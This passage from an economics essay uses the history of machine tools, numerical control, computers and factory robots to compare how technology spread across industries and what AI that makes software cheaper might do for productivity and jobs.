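| Cars, from about 1900 | Bicycle factories and their machines | Stronger steels, more automatic machine tools |

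Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island company, both sold and used machine tools. Until 1885 it produced more sewing machines than machine tools by value (McDougall, 1966, *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*). In 1862 it designed a milling machine for a musket maker that needed to cut spiral grooves in drills, and it later sold the same design to makers of locks, sewing machines and locomotives. It could find faults in its machine tools by using them, as today's AI developers can with their coding agents.

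Skilled people also carried techniques from one industry to another. Albert Eames had worked in firearms before he introduced a new press for making casting moulds at a sewing-machine company around 1873. Some of Brown and Sharpe's workers left to found their own firms, as Thomson (2010) describes in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*. Inventors struggled with the typewriter until they took it to Remington, a gunmaker with skilled machinists. The much older locomotive industry made crankpins on lathes developed for bicycle wheel hubs.

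The speed of these transfers varied widely. The armory at Harper's Ferry was forging parts with dies by 1827, but sewing-machine makers didn't adopt the method until 1856, because there was hardly a sewing-machine industry before then. Many factories that made only bicycles in 1900 were making mainly cars by 1905. Much of the eighty years between the first interchangeable muskets and the car industry was therefore a wait for new products. This particular delay doesn't apply to AI, since law firms and accounting departments already exist.

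Machine tools spread only to work that involved shaping metal, and the most automated ones were worth buying only for large production runs. *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) describes the extreme case, the linked machines that Ford installed in Cleveland around 1950 to make engine blocks. They were expensive and almost impossible to adapt to a different product. Yet the US General Accounting Office reported in 1976 that about 75 percent of metal parts came from small batches. Skilled machinists were still guiding tools by hand for much of this work a century and a half after the armories.

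The machine-tool industry's own productivity grew slowly. Duke and Brand (1981) found that its output per hour rose 1.1 percent a year from 1958 to 1980, compared with 2.8 percent for manufacturing as a whole. Over those 22 years, these rates compound to 27 percent and 84 percent. Growth was slow partly because toolmakers kept their skilled workers during recessions. An industry can therefore supply important technology to others without large productivity gains of its own. Similarly, a large rise in programmers' output is a poor measure of what other sectors will gain.

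### Machine tools that follow a program

In numerical control (NC), a program guides the cutting tool. Carlsson traces the idea to 1948, when the engineer John Parsons saw plans for an aircraft whose wing panels had to be milled from thick slabs of aluminium. The US Air Force then paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop the technology. Early programs were patterns of holes in a paper tape, which determined how motors moved the tool.

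The first customers for NC machine tools had different needs from other industries. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, note that aircraft makers often worked under contracts in which the government covered their costs and added a profit. They could afford precise, expensive machines that made little sense for a small workshop. The historian David Noble argues more generally that the form of NC depended on the military, large corporations and universities as well as on what was technically possible.

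By 1983, about thirty years after the first numerically controlled (NC) machine, only 4.7 percent of the machine tools in US metalworking were NC, according to *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984). The report came from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. The 4.7 percent figure understates how much work NC tools did, because firms ran their new machines more than their old ones. Some experts thought NC tools made as many as half of the parts produced in machine shops. But the users were still mostly large firms and suppliers to the aerospace and defence industries.

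High prices and difficult programming were obstacles to the adoption of numerically controlled (NC) machine tools. An NC machine cost $80,000 to $150,000 or more, compared with $10,000 to $30,000 for a conventional one. NC took over much of the machinist's work but created the job of part programmer, which GAO said required both a machinist's skill and a mathematician's understanding of computer languages. Some firms told the trade press that training a programmer took up to two years. The standard language, APT, came from the Air Force project and was too complicated for most shops outside aerospace.

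Coding AI would have removed the second obstacle. To estimate the effect, suppose each NC machine cost $80,000 more than a conventional one, and training a programmer cost two years' pay at $25,000 a year.

| | Shop with one NC machine | Shop with ten NC machines |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the machines | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Training one programmer | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Saving if programming is free | 38% | 6% |

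Free programming would have helped small shops most, and OTA said these shops lacked the resources to train staff. For large users, cheaper machines mattered far more than free programming. Japanese toolmakers supplied cheaper machines from the late 1960s, using simpler designs that left out costly sensors. These machines were at first too imprecise for aircraft but good enough for other industries. In the mid-1970s, microprocessors made NC tools cheaper and easier to reprogram, and the industry began to call the technology computer numerical control (CNC).

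Boustan and colleagues estimate how far CNC then spread by combining the types of tool each industry used in 1958 with CNC's later share of German, Japanese and Italian exports of each type. In the early 1970s, CNC tools made up less than 5 percent of the value of each industry's tools. By 1990 the estimated share had risen to 40 percent for aircraft and 25 percent for motor vehicles. These figures estimate each industry's exposure to CNC, because nobody recorded how many CNC tools each one bought. Even so, NC seems to have taken about 40 years to become common outside the sector that first paid for it.

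Faster machining also helped factories less than the machines' speed suggested. GAO cites an estimate that a part spent under 5 percent of its time in the shop on a machine. The rest went mainly on waiting, moving parts and setting up. If an order took 20 working days, instant machining would have saved less than one day. Agents at Anthropic have a similar problem, because they wait for people during most of their sessions.

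In their 2022 draft, Boustan and colleagues found that total employment rose in the industries most exposed to CNC machine tools, because college graduates gained more jobs than less-educated workers lost. The summary of their revised paper, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, emphasises a fall in production jobs and doesn't mention a rise in the total. Both versions find higher output per worker. In the revised paper, affected workers moved from metalworking to other kinds of manufacturing, and some went back to school. Such moves would be harder if AI were automating many kinds of office work at the same time.

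### Making computers and using them

Computers are the clearest case of one sector moving ahead of the others. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's figures for TFP growth from 1987 to 2017. The last column shows the compounded growth over those 30 years.

| US industry | TFP growth per year | Output from the same inputs in 2017 (1987 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 12.8% | 47 |
| Publishing, including software | 1.8% | 1.7 |
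| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Retail | 1.7% | 1.7 |

The 47-fold rise reflects better products as well as cheaper ones, because statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Carmakers and shops bought enormous numbers of these improved computers, and software publishers' products run on them, but TFP in all three industries grew at an ordinary rate.

The computer industry's size limited its direct contribution. If an industry accounts for 2 percent of GDP and its TFP grows by 12.8 percent a year, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the whole economy's TFP growth. Computers could add more only by making their users more productive.

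Users can gain without any rise in their measured TFP. If a bank buys its clerks better computers, each clerk may handle more accounts, but TFP subtracts the contribution of the new equipment. Economists therefore estimate separately how much producing and using information technology (IT) add to output per hour. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that the two together explained about two thirds of the rise in US productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh later produced figures for a longer period, in percentage points a year.

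| | 1973–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| From higher productivity in making IT | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| From investment in IT across the economy | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| From everything else | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

In every period, using IT added more to growth than making it, so the benefits reached other sectors. But those benefits were largest for only about five years, although computers had been getting cheaper for decades. After 2000, most growth came from other sources, at least by this method's measure. Some of that growth may have been a delayed benefit of computers, because the method doesn't count the investment in new procedures that produces the productivity J-curve.

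The Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan offers a reason for the slow response. A new computer makes a firm more productive indirectly, by letting it invent new uses for the machine. This process, which Bresnahan calls co-invention, often requires changes to the business. A supermarket gains only a little from scanning groceries at the till until it uses the sales records to change what it orders. Chipmakers could improve the computer, but they couldn't work out how each supermarket should run its stockroom.

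### Whether uneven progress holds industries back

Computers may have done less for other industries because the rest of those industries' suppliers were improving slowly. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) tested this idea. It uses the example of cars, which better engine software and sensors can't improve much if batteries stay the same. Lithium-ion batteries made mass-produced electric cars possible, as well as new uses such as drones.

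In *Bottlenecks*, a slow supplier makes it harder for its customers to innovate. This differs from weak links in the Jones–Tonetti formula, where a slow task limits how much an economy can produce with the technology it has.

Acemoglu and colleagues followed 462 US manufacturing industries in five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. From input–output tables, they worked out how much each industry bought from every other. They then calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers and the variance, a measure of how far individual suppliers were from that average. Larger suppliers counted for more in both. Their equation is, in simplified form:

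industry's TFP growth = b × suppliers' average TFP growth + c × variance of suppliers' TFP growth + other factors

Suppose a carmaker spends the same amount on electronics and batteries. If both improve by 4 percent, the average is 4 percent and the variance is zero. If electronics improve by 8 percent and batteries not at all, the average is still 4 percent, but the variance is large. A negative c means the carmaker's productivity grows more slowly in the second case.

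Acemoglu and colleagues found a c of −0.74, or −0.91 when they allowed each industry its own long-run trend. Both estimates are more than six times their standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Doubling the variance among an industry's suppliers is associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points lower. As the theory predicts, an industry does better when its worst-performing suppliers improve faster, even if the average across its suppliers is the same.

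The variance rose considerably over the period. The study estimates that if it had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast from 1997 to 2007. The 2023 draft says that rate would have exceeded growth in the previous two decades, while the published version, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), says it would have been close to it. In another calculation, the ten fastest-growing industries are slowed by a fifth and the slower half are sped up just enough to keep suppliers' average growth the same. Manufacturing TFP growth then rises by 1.1 percentage points.

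The industries that hold others back most include basic inorganic chemicals, electronic connectors and surface active agents (the chemicals that make detergents work). Makers of medical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves are among those with the most to gain from more even progress.

In the theory behind the equation, better software helps the industries that buy it, just as progress by any supplier helps its customers. Uneven progress only makes the benefit smaller. The equation can wrongly show harm to customers when one supplier gets extremely far ahead, because variance grows with the square of the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues derived it as an approximation for modest differences, so it is unsuitable for calculating the effect of software becoming free.

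The main difficulty is that fast and slow suppliers may differ for reasons that also affect their customers. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to rule this out by using technological progress in other countries to predict which American suppliers would improve, and got similar results. They also found that future unevenness among an industry's suppliers didn't predict the industry's growth today, which it might have done if a lasting trend were responsible.

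Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, raise the more serious objection that the study's productivity figures look very different from those in other datasets, which show US productivity growth speeding up in the mid-1990s and slowing only in the mid-2000s. So for most of the decade in which the study finds manufacturing held back, the wider economy was growing fast. When Fernald and Piga repeated the analysis with data they consider better, uneven progress among suppliers seemed, if anything, to be good for growth.

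Their data have a weakness too, because they divide the economy into fewer, broader industries. A single category that includes batteries, connectors and motors would hide the differences the theory is about. This could explain why the harmful effect disappeared, but it is a weaker explanation for why the sign reversed. Fernald and Piga also found that correcting some oddities in the original data made the original result stronger.

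The study's strongest evidence comes from patents, because it doesn't rely on the disputed productivity figures. Technology fields produce fewer patents when the fields they draw on advance unevenly, and the same is true of firms. However, the study finds only a modest link between patents and productivity. It is therefore plausible that slow suppliers can hold back invention, but the estimate that manufacturing productivity could have grown twice as fast is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

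### Robots in car factories

General Motors (GM) put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, at a plant in New Jersey. It handled hot metal parts from a die-casting machine, a dangerous job that required the same movements each time. By the end of 1982, according to OTA, about 48,000 robots were in operation worldwide, with two thirds of them in Japan and 6,301 in the United States.

Carmakers used robots mainly for spot welding and spray painting. Both jobs were repetitive, the tool followed a predictable path, and the robot needed to sense very little. OTA describes a similar job at a factory in Massachusetts, where a welder taught a robot to join about a dozen seams on a metal frame. He moved the arm to the start and end of each seam and pressed a button to record the position. The robot could then repeat the job on identical frames. But if a frame was half an inch out of place, the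 robot would leave a useless lump of metal beside the joint.

Forecasters expected robots to spread much faster than they did. One 1983 projection put 133,800 robots in use in the United States by 1992, a 21-fold rise in ten years. An investment analyst told OTA that the projection might be 30 to 50 percent too high, while the robot industry thought it might be too low. The actual number in the early 1990s was less than half the forecast, so even the analyst was probably too optimistic.

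GM's experience in the 1980s helps explain the error. The company spent tens of billions of dollars modernising its plants and products, and in 1985 it opened a factory in Detroit and Hamtramck with about 260 robots. The new equipment was hard to coordinate. Some robots painted each other instead of the cars, and the line often stopped while engineers looked for the fault.

Meanwhile, GM and Toyota jointly ran an older plant in Fremont, California, with much less new automation and many of the workers GM had laid off there. Researchers at MIT estimated that assembling a car took about 19 hours at Fremont and 31 at a conventional GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Fremont had adopted Toyota's way of organising work, in which employees stopped the line to fix problems as they arose. The comparison shows how much a carmaker could gain without many robots, though it doesn't isolate the effect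 of robots themselves.

Suppliers of factory automation also found that making the machines was the smaller part of their business. A chapter of the same OTA report concludes that system planning and other services were more important. System integration is still the more important part today, which makes robots harder to sell to small firms than computers are.

Robots eventually spread, but unevenly. Four industries account for about 70 percent of their use in the United States, with carmakers at 38 percent and electronics firms at 15 percent. Worldwide, the number of industrial robots grew roughly a hundredfold from 1982 to 2024, doubling about every six and a half years, although definitions of a robot have changed. South Korea has about one robot for every ten manufacturing workers, while the world average is one for every 56. This suggests that many countries could use far more robots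 even if the technology did not improve.

Robots spread more slowly beyond car manufacturing than computers spread beyond offices because each new task brought its own engineering problems. A spreadsheet program works as well for a farmer as for a banker, but a welding robot needs new fixtures, grippers and safety equipment before it can pack biscuits. Until recently, it would also have coped poorly with a biscuit that was out of line. Robot models that learn from demonstrations may reduce these problems.

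### Jobs in the industries that buy from the leader

Rapid progress in one industry also shifts jobs between industries. In 2018, David Autor and Anna Salomons studied four decades of industry data from rich countries. They used growth in total factor productivity as a sign of automation, focusing on increases that occurred in the same industry across many countries. Employment fell in the industries where productivity rose, but gains elsewhere more than offset the losses, partly because industries that bought their output hired more people and partly because higher incomes raised overall demand.

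If software followed this pattern, programmers would lose jobs while companies that buy software would hire more people. A bank with cheaper software, for example, might offer new services and need staff to run them. But in the earlier pattern, labour's share of income fell in the industries that became more productive, and gains elsewhere did not make up for that.

TFP is a loose measure of automation, since it also rises when managers cut waste or products improve. The job gains in customer industries also depended on there being work that the new technology couldn't do. Banks that bought cheaper computers, for example, still needed people to advise customers on their mortgages.

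### What growth needed besides better machines

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests that even decades of progress in a leading sector aren't enough to sustain growth. In their accounting, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper than a person, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. Suppose a payroll clerk and a machine both cost $20 for each batch of payslips. Replacing the clerk saves nothing at first, but if the machine's cost falls to $5 over the next ten years while the clerk's would have stayed at $20, the firm ends up saving $15 a batch.

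Jones and Tonetti therefore divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

US business TFP grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital received about 35 percent of income. If machines improved by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people, their faster improvement contributed 0.35 times 3.6, or about 1.3 points a year, which accounts for all of the growth. The paper's January 2026 draft put the difference at 5 points or more, which would make the baseline, the growth left after subtracting that contribution, negative.

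In a counterfactual where firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines already in use kept improving at their historical rate, essentially all of the TFP growth up to 2023 disappears. The same inputs would have produced about as much at the end of the period as at the start, rather than about 2.4 times as much.

If the work of typists, switchboard operators and bookkeepers had hardly sped up, it would have limited growth however good the looms became. In fact, machines took over one of these jobs after another, and growth continued because the range of automated tasks kept widening.

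The exact result is uncertain because, like the forecasts, it depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, and it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. But the main point, that improving the same machines forever brings smaller and smaller gains, holds for any elasticity below 1.

### What software has in common with each case

If AI only makes software cheaper, computers are the closest comparison. Nearly every industry buys computers and software, both improve much faster than most of the things they are used with, and users have to reorganise to benefit. IT's contribution to productivity growth rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year between the first two periods in the table. Over the five years to 2000, that increase added just under 5 percent to output per hour, which is within the 1 to 6 percent estimated for free software.

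AI developers are more like the machine-tool builders. They can use what they learn from programmers to build a model that also drafts contracts, much as Brown and Sharpe sold a machine designed for one industry to several others. In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's analysis to computing and observes that in some markets the main customer is also a technologist. Coding is such a market, because programmers can adapt an AI tool themselves. Accountants and nurses usually can't, so AI developers will have to learn more about those jobs to transfer the technology successfully.

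Like welding robots, today's AI models can perform impressively on well-defined tasks. In physical work, a forecaster who extrapolates from the first industry to automate may underestimate how much engineering the next one needs.

These comparisons fail because AI can also do some of the work that slowed the earlier technologies. People had to redesign lathes for bicycle factories and decide how a supermarket with a computer should order its stock, and there were never enough people who understood both the technology and the business. An AI model can write the program for a machine tool, study a company's records and propose a new procedure. Co-invention might then take months instead of years, at least in businesses that work mostly on computers.

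AI may also do the customers' own work. When computers became cheaper, a bank still needed people for the work computers couldn't do, so cheaper inputs could lead customers to hire. If the model that writes the bank's software can also advise on mortgages, the bank may expand without hiring many people. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, AI would then be widening the range of automated tasks as well as improving existing machines. Past growth depended on this kind of automation, which could happen much faster with AI than it did with single-purpose tools.

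The old limits on automating physical work largely remain. OTA visited a Connecticut machine shop that had 48 shop-floor workers, began using NC around 1966 and had 23 NC machines by 1983. Even if an AI had written all of the shop's programs from the first day, the machines would still have cost about $1.8 million at OTA's lowest price for 1983.
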